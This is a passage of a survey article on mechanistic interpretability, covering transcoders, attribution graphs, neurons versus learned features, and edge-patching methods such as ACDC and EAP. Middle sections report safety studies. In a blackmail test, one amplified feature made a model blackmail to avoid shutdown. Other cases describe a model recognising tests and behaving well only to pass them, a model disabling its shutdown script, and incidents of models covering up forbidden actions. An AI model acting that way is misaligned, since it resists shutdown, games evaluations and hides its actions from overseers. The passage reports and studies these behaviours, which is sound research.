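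In other cases the label leads to the wrong prediction. Goel and two colleagues at Anthropic asked a language model for the colour of grass and looked at which features were active. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the model's MLP blocks with a small number of active features. Two of them looked like the same "green" feature because they fired on similar text, raised the probability of similar output words and were active on the same word of the question. But when the researchers inhibited them one at a time, the answer changed from "Green" to "Red" for only one of them.

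Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced the difference to what each feature connects to. They ranked later features by virtual weights, the kind of direct link Elhage and colleagues described, adjusted for how the linked features are active together. The feature with no effect on the answer connected to later features for hex codes, the numerical colour codes used in web pages. The other connected to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". They therefore predicted that the colour-code feature would matter if the question were about codes. When they asked for the hex code of green and inhibited that feature, the answer changed from the code for green to the code for blue.

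They then tested the idea on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
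|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same text, plus the output words it promotes | 0.446 |
| The same text, plus the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Connections helped more than output words did, but the model was often wrong even when given all the information. Ten groups is a small sample, and the team asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The team also chose features that looked alike, so labels were bound to do badly. The advantage of connections might be smaller for randomly chosen features.

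A defender of labels could reply that "green" was too coarse. "Green as a colour code" and "the colour name green" would have distinguished the features, and a careful reader might have arrived at those labels from the activating text, much of which was computer code. This is reasonable, but the researchers used the connections to find the better labels. The reply also stretches the idea of what a unit encodes, because "promotes the word green" describes what the feature does to the network as well as what it detects.

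The team found a similar pattern in a blackmail test. In the scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses to blackmail the person. The researchers had several candidate features related to desperation. Only one connected to features that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others connected to features about discussing it. When the researchers amplified each candidate, only that one led the model to blackmail. Testing every candidate was enough to discover this without knowing the connections, but someone with thousands of candidates could use the connections to decide which to test first.

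### Useful without a circuit

The case against requiring connections is strongest where the goal is practical. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic built a steering vector (a direction added to or subtracted from a model's activations) to represent the awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

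Nanda and colleagues use this as their main example of what partial understanding can achieve. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years. Nobody needed to know how the model detected a test or how that information reached its decision.

A researcher can change a behaviour without tracing connections, but may then have trouble explaining why it changed. In this example, several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not lead to blackmail, so Lindsey's team had to investigate further to find out what each vector was doing. Nanda and colleagues say that a core difficulty in such work is making sure a change in behaviour comes from lower awareness of the test and isn't a side effect of the steering.

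*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler detection method that traces no circuit. It trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. However, a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation without showing which parts of the activation the model uses. The training also doesn't directly reward faithful explanations, and the team checked its findings with independent methods.

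Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. While solving maths problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Nanda and colleagues read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

### Two teams change course

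Experiences like these helped change priorities at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 eight members of its mechanistic interpretability team announced that they had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on nearer-term safety problems, and would judge progress by performance on concrete tasks. They were disappointed with the results of the more ambitious work, including their own. Models had also become more interesting to study because they now showed behaviours such as recognising when they were being tested. Most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act in complex environments.

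Their list of obstacles to complete reverse-engineering includes superposition spread across several layers and the errors left when learned features replace a model's activations. It also includes self-repair, where later parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers have removed. Self-repair is a particular problem for measuring connections, because a component can seem unimportant only because others compensate for its absence. The unit *m* in the window example had much the same effect.

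Nanda and colleagues argue that a researcher who wants to make advanced AI safer will usually achieve more by starting from a practical problem. They don't argue that explanations can do without connections. They say they can't rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering will work with more time, and they don't want everyone to stop. They also consider understanding a phenomenon a legitimate goal, as long as researchers test that understanding with predictions that could fail, such as the effect of an intervention.

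One commenter on the post objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important discoveries, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone planned for results within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The success of a steering vector shows what partial understanding can do now, but it can't settle what a fuller explanation might make possible later. Cammarata, writing ten months after the DeepMind team, thinks the outlook for mechanistic interpretability may be much better than he had feared.

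Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Its earlier goal had explicitly included connections, because the team wanted to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

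Anthropic's team wants to inspect activations directly, largely because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. For a monitor, it may be enough that activations reveal a warning sign.

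The team also investigates incidents in which models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which aspects of the situation drove its decision. Reading the activations might show what the model was thinking. Finding out what drove the decision takes at least an intervention, because a thought can be present in the activations without influencing what the model does.

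## Should the nodes be neurons or learned features?

To find out what drove a decision, researchers have to follow connections through the network, so they must first choose which nodes those connections join. The same weights give different edges depending on the choice. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations *n*₁ and *n*₂, and a later unit adds them. If neurons are the nodes, two edges lead into the later unit, each with weight 1.

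A researcher could instead describe the layer with two learned features. Feature *p* raises both neurons equally, while feature *q* raises the first and lowers the second:

```
n1 = p + q
n2 = p - q
output = n1 + n2 = 2p
```

Now only one edge leads into the later unit, from *p* with a weight of 2, and *q* has no connection to the output. If the later unit copied *n*₁ and ignored *n*₂, the neuron graph would have one edge and the feature graph two. Both graphs give the right output for every input, so the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either.

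### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder, as used in Gorton's study of InceptionV1, approximates a layer's activations by adding up the directions of a few active features. This provides nodes but not the edges between them. A signal travelling from a feature before an MLP block to one after the block passes through thousands of neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function, so the first feature's effect on the second depends on what else is active.

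A transcoder gets around this by imitating the MLP block. It reads the block's input *x* and learns to predict the block's output:

```
z      = f(W_enc x + b_enc)     how active each feature is
MLP(x) ≈ W_dec z + b_dec        predicted output of the block
```

The function *f* sets most entries of *z* to zero. Each feature reads from the direction given by *W_enc* and writes to the direction given by *W_dec*. The virtual weight between two features is the dot product of the earlier feature's writing direction and the later feature's reading direction. Elhage and colleagues calculated virtual weights between attention heads in a similar way.

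Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Their largest dictionary for an 18-layer language model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on average at each token (a word or part of a word). When the transcoder replaced the MLP blocks, the model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. The test excluded easy prompts, where the original was at least 80 per cent confident.

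### Attribution graphs

A replacement that agrees with the original half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the team makes two adjustments for each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong about each MLP block's output. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each position, along with the factors that rescale the vectors between layers. The adjusted model gives exactly the original output, and the input to each feature becomes a simple sum. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the value

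*A* = *a*ₛ × *w*

where *a*ₛ is the source's activation and *w* is the weight from *s* to *t*. If one source has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5. If another has an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.4, it contributes −0.8, and the target receives 0.7 in total. The weight is fixed for that prompt, but the part of it that runs through attention heads would differ on another prompt.

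The result is an attribution graph. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates features for writing its first letter, and these feed both a "DAG" feature and the output. Even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges, so the team keeps only the most influential parts. This typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

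The adjusted model matches the original output by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether they do by ablating features in the original model. The graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also applied the same disturbance to both models, and the responses were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers.

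The type of transcoder also changes the edges. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph merges them into features in the first layer, which makes it much easier to read. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph can't show. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does this too, the simpler graph misrepresents it.

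### What the graphs leave out

The corrections for the transcoder's mistakes appear in the graph as error nodes. These send signals to later features but have no incoming edges, so tracing stops there. In one test, a request for malware used scrambled spelling, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

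Freezing attention removes a different part of the explanation, namely why the model attends to particular words. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Earlier work on attention heads had explained this behaviour, and Ameisen and colleagues say their method could be seen as a step backwards here. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise shows information flowing from option B but not how the model identified 1945 as correct.

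The graphs also show only active features by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question mentions someone well known. To explain why the model answers, a researcher has to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but these features don't appear in the graph unless someone adds them.

Even the number of features that do a single job depends on the transcoder. The team wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger dictionaries split such jobs among more features. The team often groups similar features by hand, which obscures some of the differences between them.

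### From a picture of Mars to a word

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to Gemma-3-4B-it, a Google model that accepts images and text. A vision transformer turns the image into 256 vectors, which a 34-layer language model processes along with the text. The team trained a transcoder for each of the language model's 34 MLP blocks. Each transcoder has about 164,000 features, with 48 active at a time. The graph therefore begins with the finished image vectors and doesn't cover how the vision transformer produced them.

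The team traced the prompt "This is the planet" once with a picture of Mars and once with a picture of Earth. Then, using the Mars picture, they suppressed the middle-layer features for the appearance of Mars and activated those for Earth. Later features and the final answer changed to ones related to Earth. Since the team didn't alter the later features directly, the result supports the connections leading to them as a group, but it doesn't test any single edge. The team ran the experiment on the version of the model with transcoders in it, so the original model might respond differently.

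In another case, the model can miscount the fingers in pictures of six-fingered hands. The tracing suggests that general features for hands strongly activate "five", while visual features for the digit 6 stay about as weak as those for unrelated numbers. The model also has features for counting objects in images. A list of features would include both the hand and counting features, but the edges may explain why the hand features have more influence on the answer.

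Features were hard to label when simple sums were presented as images. For 1 + 2, the team found visual features for the numeral 3 in the middle layers, but had difficulty telling features that carry out a calculation from features that represent its result. They also found many near-duplicate visual features. Experts had to group the features and build each circuit by hand, which made the method hard to evaluate quantitatively.

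### From fire to anger

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) put transcoders inside vision transformers to study how these models recognise abstract concepts such as "angry". They suspected that the models rely on concrete things such as fire or an upset face. They tested OpenCLIP-ViT-B/32 and DINOv2 on icons, which have little background, using transcoders with 49,152 features per layer.

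For each icon, they started at the score for the abstract concept and traced back every edge that raised it. They ranked features with a measure called MassFlow, which starts with one unit of credit at the score and divides it among the incoming edges. If one feature contributes 3 and another contributes 1, the first gets three quarters of the credit and the second gets a quarter. MassFlow then divides each feature's share among that feature's own inputs. Edges that lower a score get no credit, so the circuit omits inhibition, which was important in the curve and dog-head circuits.

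In OpenCLIP, features for colours and shapes dominated the circuits, but features for objects, text and abstract ideas made up a larger share in later layers. When an icon was mainly a written word, many paths went from features for colours and strokes to features for text. For a "bang" icon, one path ran through features for black strokes, a cartoon style and lettering. This shift to text was much weaker in DINOv2.

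The team then added random noise to the outputs of features on the paths with the most MassFlow. At one of the higher noise levels, disturbing half the MassFlow cut the probability of the correct concept to about a seventh. The same noise in randomly chosen features had a far smaller effect. In a recovery test, restoring the circuit plus another 3 to 4 per cent of strongly active features brought the score almost back to its original level. A random circuit of the same size failed even when the team restored every feature outside it.

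These experiments are good evidence that the chosen features matter, and the team used connections to choose them. But adding noise to a feature disturbs all of its effects on later layers, so the test doesn't isolate the edge from fire to "angry". The team also averaged activations over the image patches, which removes information about position.

The names of the nodes are less certain. An AI model, GPT-5-nano, listed what was visible in each icon, and the team gave each feature the words whose presence best matched its activity. For each icon, they then removed any word for something the icon didn't contain. A feature that responds to both red things and circles would be labelled "red" for a red square and might get both labels for a red circle. This makes each path easier to read, but it obscures the fact that the feature is still polysemantic. Human annotators found a specific relation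 in 74.6 per cent of the links between a concrete thing and an abstract concept, compared with 22.9 per cent of mismatched pairs.

### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

Researchers can also use connections to separate a neuron's meanings without training a transcoder. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) split polysemantic neurons in ResNets, a family of convolutional image classifiers. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most and calculated how much every neuron in the layer below contributed on each image. They measured this contribution by multiplying the lower neuron's activation by how strongly a small change in it affects the higher neuron. They then grouped images with similar contributions and treated each group as a separate "virtual" neuron. For example, this method split a neuron that responded to both mazes and hairy dogs into two.

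A made-up neuron shows why contributions can work better than activations. It receives fur and maze walls with a weight of 1 each and ignores grass:

| Photograph | Activations below (fur, walls, grass) | Contributions (fur, walls, grass) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 3, 0, 5 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Dog indoors | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Hedge maze on a lawn | 0, 3, 5 | 0, 3, 0 |

The dog on the lawn is closer to the maze (a distance of 4.2) than to the other dog (5.0) when we compare activations, because the lawn and maze pictures both contain grass. The two dogs have identical contributions, however. Dreyer and colleagues found a similar problem in a real neuron for vegetation on the horizon, where planes and boats in the pictures affected the activations.

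They evaluated the groups with CLIP, a separate model that measures how alike images are. Grouping by contributions gave more distinct sets of images than grouping by activations. However, the method returns as many groups as the researcher requests, usually two, so it would also split a neuron with a single meaning. The virtual neurons also share one output, because the original neuron sends the same signal along the same outgoing weights whether it has detected a dog or a maze. Later layers therefore need other neurons to tell the two apart.

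A neuron's meanings can be separated using the texts that activate it, as well as its connections. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to sort the texts that activate a language model's neuron by meaning and revise the descriptions. Its descriptions predicted activations better than those from methods that make only one attempt. This approach can separate what a neuron responds to, but it doesn't show what the network does with each response.

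### Neurons as nodes in language models

The main argument for learned features has been that individual neurons respond to too many unrelated things, especially in language models. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of MLP neurons are as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. In a task that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps and could change the model's answer by altering them.

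Other comparisons favour features. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did much better than neurons on every measure they used, including interpretability. Their neuron baseline kept only activations above a threshold, which also discards any strongly negative ones. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that features from sparse autoencoders influenced the facts a model produced more than neurons did, and separated related from unrelated facts more clearly. These results are compatible with a small circuit of neurons for one task, because a neuron may be easy to use in that task and still respond to many other things.

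In the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP block in such a model consists of many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the team removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert neuron activations on each pass, the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in the top or bottom 3 per cent of their range.

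They then asked what each neuron does when it is strongly active. For many inputs, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. They sorted these small circuits into groups called modes, each corresponding to one role. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one mode that accounted for nearly all their causal effect. One neuron's main role concerns Colorado, and a rare one concerns tornadoes.

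The team treats these roles as more fundamental than whether the activating texts look alike, because texts about different subjects could trigger the same calculation and similar texts could trigger different ones. So the strongest recent case for neurons as nodes drops the learned dictionary but still relies heavily on connections, describing a neuron partly by its neighbours.

Their tests of the written descriptions mostly concern when a neuron fires. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and described it in words. A second model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. The team also ablated neurons and replaced their strong activations with values predicted from the descriptions, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. They could also use the descriptions to produce text that activated neurons more strongly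 than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 73 per cent figure comes from the more demanding test, which requires predicted activations close enough for the rest of the model to use. Random text is an easy comparison, since few passages would mention the subject. The two "green" features that Goel and colleagues studied could both pass a comparison with random text, although only one affected the model's answer about grass. None of these tests requires the description to specify which later neurons use the output. They support the view that a short description can predict a neuron's activity without listing its connections, at least when the neuron is strongly active.

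### Describing a neuron by what it writes

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, start from a neuron's output. An MLP neuron can have many triggers, but it always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so a negative activation reverses the vector. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the neuron's activating texts didn't mention John.

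In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to switch off many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

They read the vectors with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts a model is ready to put into words. Elie explains the calculation simply in *J-space, open models*. A researcher nudges the residual stream at one layer, records how the final layer changes, and averages the result over many prompts and positions. Multiplying this average by the weights that produce the model's output shows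 which words the nudge makes more likely.

This description doesn't list any connections, but the lens includes their combined effect, because a nudge reaches the final layer both directly and through the attention heads and MLP blocks in between. The average can't show which route matters. The earlier window unit, whose direct connection and copying unit cancelled out, would appear to have no effect when measured this way.

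The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests whether such descriptions are useful. Neurons chosen by their triggers and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding these neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

### A smaller share but a larger number

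The sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues come from a single model. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning every token passes through all their MLP neurons. In all four dense families, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. For Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the number rose about twentyfold.

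| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The number of neurons matters more than the share for tracing connections, because twenty times as many neurons means roughly 400 times as many pairs that might be connected. Short descriptions of individual neurons don't reduce the number of pairs to check.

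However, these numbers cover everything the model does to predict a token, including grammar and style. A circuit for one behaviour can be far smaller, as the 100 neurons for verb agreement suggest. The test may also be slightly stricter for larger models, because their loss is usually lower, so 2.9 per cent of it is a smaller amount.

The study raises two further doubts about the model that Tigges and colleagues used. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because it is active on every token. Counting its neurons raises the share kept under their rule from about 8 to about 18 per cent, although ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple grouping method instead, the neurons looked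 almost as selective. Part of a neuron's apparent meaning would then depend on the router. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the router depends much less on what the token is.

### Clean neurons and crowded connections

Linsefors (2026) suggests in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that both sides may be partly right. Linsefors believes that typical transformers compress many features into the residual stream but not into the MLP neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Another is that the residual stream needs compression much more. In ViT-Base, for instance, 36,864 MLP neurons write to a stream with only 768 dimensions.

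Linsefors also cites a method from Goodfire's *interpreting lm parameters* that breaks a language model's weights into simple parts and minimizes the number used on any input. With this method, the MLP blocks had fewer active parts than neurons. That would be expected if neurons weren't in superposition, but minimizing the number of active parts may also merge some that are separate. Gorton's extra curve features came from a convolutional network, so they don't refute Linsefors. Linsefors presents the view as a current belief about well-trained models that are close to full capacity.

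If this is correct, neurons could be good nodes and still have confusing edges. With 48 neurons for every dimension of the stream, the vector that one neuron writes will overlap with the directions that many unrelated neurons read. Multiplying the weights then gives a connection between two neurons even if that connection does nothing useful. Learned features have the same problem. According to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, even a perfect set of features would have to communicate through the crowded stream, which could create "interference weights" that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

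Researchers can't remove these false edges by looking at the weights alone. They could keep only the edges between nodes that are often active together, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that this would also discard real inhibitory edges. If one feature reliably keeps another from firing, the two are never active at the same time.

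## How is the importance of a connection measured?

Researchers can't distinguish useful edges from accidental ones by weights alone, so they intervene on the edge. They replace what one node sends to another with a corrupted value, leave everything else unchanged, and measure how much the output changes.

### Patching a single edge

Researchers can test a single connection in a transformer because the residual stream is a sum of contributions from earlier components. If they store each contribution separately, they can replace one sender's clean contribution with its corrupted one and give the new sum to a single receiver. Every other receiver still gets the clean sum.

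Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the input to a node *i* as a sum over all the earlier nodes *j*:

input to *i* = Σⱼ [ *z*ⱼᵢ *y*ⱼ + (1 − *z*ⱼᵢ) *ỹ*ⱼ ]

Here *y*ⱼ is the output of node *j* in the current run, and *ỹ*ⱼ is its output on the corrupted input. The switch *z*ⱼᵢ is 1 if the researcher keeps the edge from *j* to *i*, and 0 if they cut it. If they cut only this edge, all of node *i*'s other inputs keep their clean values.

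A made-up network shows what this adds to patching whole nodes. The input *a* is 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted:

```
u = a
v = 2u
w = -2u
y = 3a + v + w
```

On the clean input, *v* is 2, *w* is −2 and the output *y* is 3. Patching the whole node *u* changes both *v* and *w* to 0 but leaves *y* at 3, so *u* seems to do nothing. Patching only the edge from *u* to *v* leaves *w* at −2 and lowers *y* to 1. Patching only the edge from *u* to *w* leaves *v* at 2 and raises *y* to 5. Patching the whole node misses these two strong effects because they cancel.

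| Edge patched | Output *y* | Change |
|---|---|---|
| *a* → *y* | 0 | −3 |
| *a* → *u* | 3 | 0 |
| *u* → *v* | 1 | −2 |
| *u* → *w* | 5 | +2 |
| *v* → *y* | 1 | −2 |
| *w* → *y* | 5 | +2 |

The second row shows that edge tests can also miss such a unit, because cutting *a* → *u* corrupts both routes at once, just as patching *u* does.

### Following a path

Wang and colleagues used a version of this method, path patching, to trace connections between heads in GPT-2 small. They first ran the model on the original sentence and on a corrupted one, and stored the values from both runs. They then reran the original sentence with the sending head set to its corrupted value and all the other heads frozen at their original values, and recorded only what the receiving head computed. Finally, they ran the original sentence again with the receiving head set to that recorded value and let everything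 after it respond.

They froze the heads but let the MLP blocks recompute, so a "direct" connection between two heads in their circuit can run through the MLP blocks in between, which would be separate nodes in other graphs. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) later extended the method to any number of paths through any computational graph, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

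Path patching suits a researcher who already suspects a particular route. Searching the whole network this way takes far longer, because the number of edges grows quickly with the size of the model. In the graph that Conmy and colleagues use, each head has three inputs (query, key and value), and each input receives an edge from every head and MLP block in earlier layers. A model with *L* layers has *L*(*L* − 1)/2 pairs of layers. With *H* heads per layer, each pair has roughly *H* senders and 3*H* receiving inputs, which gives

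number of edges ≈ 1.5 × *L*² × *H*²

Doubling both the layers and the heads therefore multiplies the edges by about 16. For GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, the rule gives 31,104, and the exact count in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) is 32,491. CodeLlama-13B has 40 layers of 40 heads and about 3.87 million edges. The number of parameters matters much less. Gemma-2-2B has many times more parameters than GPT-2 small but only eight heads per layer, and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) counts just over 79,000 edges in it.

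### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it cuts the incoming edges one at a time and compares the new output with the full model's after each cut. The usual measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. If a cut raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves the edge out. Otherwise it puts the edge back.

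In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a year after 1517. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

ACDC needs at least one run of the model for every edge, and it tests cutting two edges together only if it has already removed one of them. In the made-up network, it would keep *v* → *y*, *w* → *y*, *u* → *v* and *u* → *w*, because cutting any one of them changes *y* by 2. It would then cut *a* → *u*, because that changes nothing. The finished circuit would contain the four edges on the paths from *u* to *y* but no edge into *u*. Cutting *v* → *y* and *w* → *y* together would have left *y* at 3 with fewer edges.

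The result also depends on the algorithm's settings. In one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments, it changed with the order in which ACDC tried the edges. ACDC also did poorly on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs when it replaced activations with those from corrupted inputs, but when it replaced them with zeros, it recovered the circuit in one of the transformers perfectly at any threshold.

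### Estimating every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate runs with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), runs the model once on the clean input and once on the corrupted one. It then does one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how sensitive the result is to each internal value. The score of an edge from *u* to *v* is

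score = (*z̃*ᵤ − *z*ᵤ) · ∂*M*/∂(input to *v*)

where *z*ᵤ and *z̃*ᵤ are the sender's clean and corrupted outputs, and *M* measures performance, for example by how much the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. The first part is how far patching would move the sender's contribution. The second is how much *M* changes for each unit of movement. The researcher ranks the edges by the size of their scores and keeps as many as they want.

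In the made-up network, with *y* as the measure, *u* → *v* scores (0 − 1) × 2 = −2 and *u* → *w* scores (0 − 1) × (−2) = +2. Both match the patching results exactly because the network is linear.

The estimate can be wrong when the slope changes between the clean and corrupted inputs. Suppose a node's output equals its input up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. The clean input is 2 and the corrupted input is 0. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. If performance is measured by KL divergence, every edge in the model gets a score of zero, because the divergence between the full model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, and the slope at a minimum is zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy therefore used other measures of performance.

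Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduced this problem by averaging the slope over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, a technique called integrated gradients. With five steps, the example looks like this:

| Input | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average slope is 0.4 and the input would change by −2, so the score is −0.8, which is close to the true effect of −1. This method, EAP-IG, takes about five times as long as EAP when it uses five steps. With one step, the two methods are identical.

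Integrated gradients normally needs between 20 and 300 steps to be accurate. EAP-IG needs far fewer to find a good circuit, and using more than three gave similar results on the tasks tested. Its scores still didn't accurately match the effects of patching, so EAP-IG is better evidence about which edges to include than about how much any one edge matters. A newer variant, EAP-GP, changes the path between the inputs to avoid flat regions, but it did worse than EAP-IG on both tasks in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026).

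An ordinary gradient from neuron A to neuron C also combines A's direct effect on C with any effect that passes through other neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* separates the two by blocking the gradient from passing through the MLP layers in between. The researchers used a modified gradient called RelP to score edges among the 1,000 most important neurons on each example. With the block, about 100,000 edges recovered over 80 per cent of the model's performance, which was better than the same method without the block and better than integrated gradients.

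### Learning which edges to keep

Bhaskar and colleagues treat the search as a training problem. In their method, Edge Pruning, each switch *z*ⱼᵢ can take any value between 0 and 1, so a node can receive a blend of a sender's clean and corrupted outputs. Training adjusts only the switches, not the model's weights. It rewards outputs close to the full model's and penalises the number of edges kept. At the end, each switch becomes 0 or 1.

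Because the switches change together, Edge Pruning can remove edges that ACDC keeps. In the made-up network, it could cut everything except *a* → *y*, which gives the right output of 3 with a single edge. But that circuit leaves out *u*, *v* and *w*, so it wouldn't help someone who wants to know how the full network computes 3. Finding a small circuit that gives the right output is a different goal from describing what the network does, and each method tends to suit one goal better than the other.

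Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on the Mary and John task, using many sentence templates. Each circuit left out about 96.6 per cent of the edges in GPT-2 small.

| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

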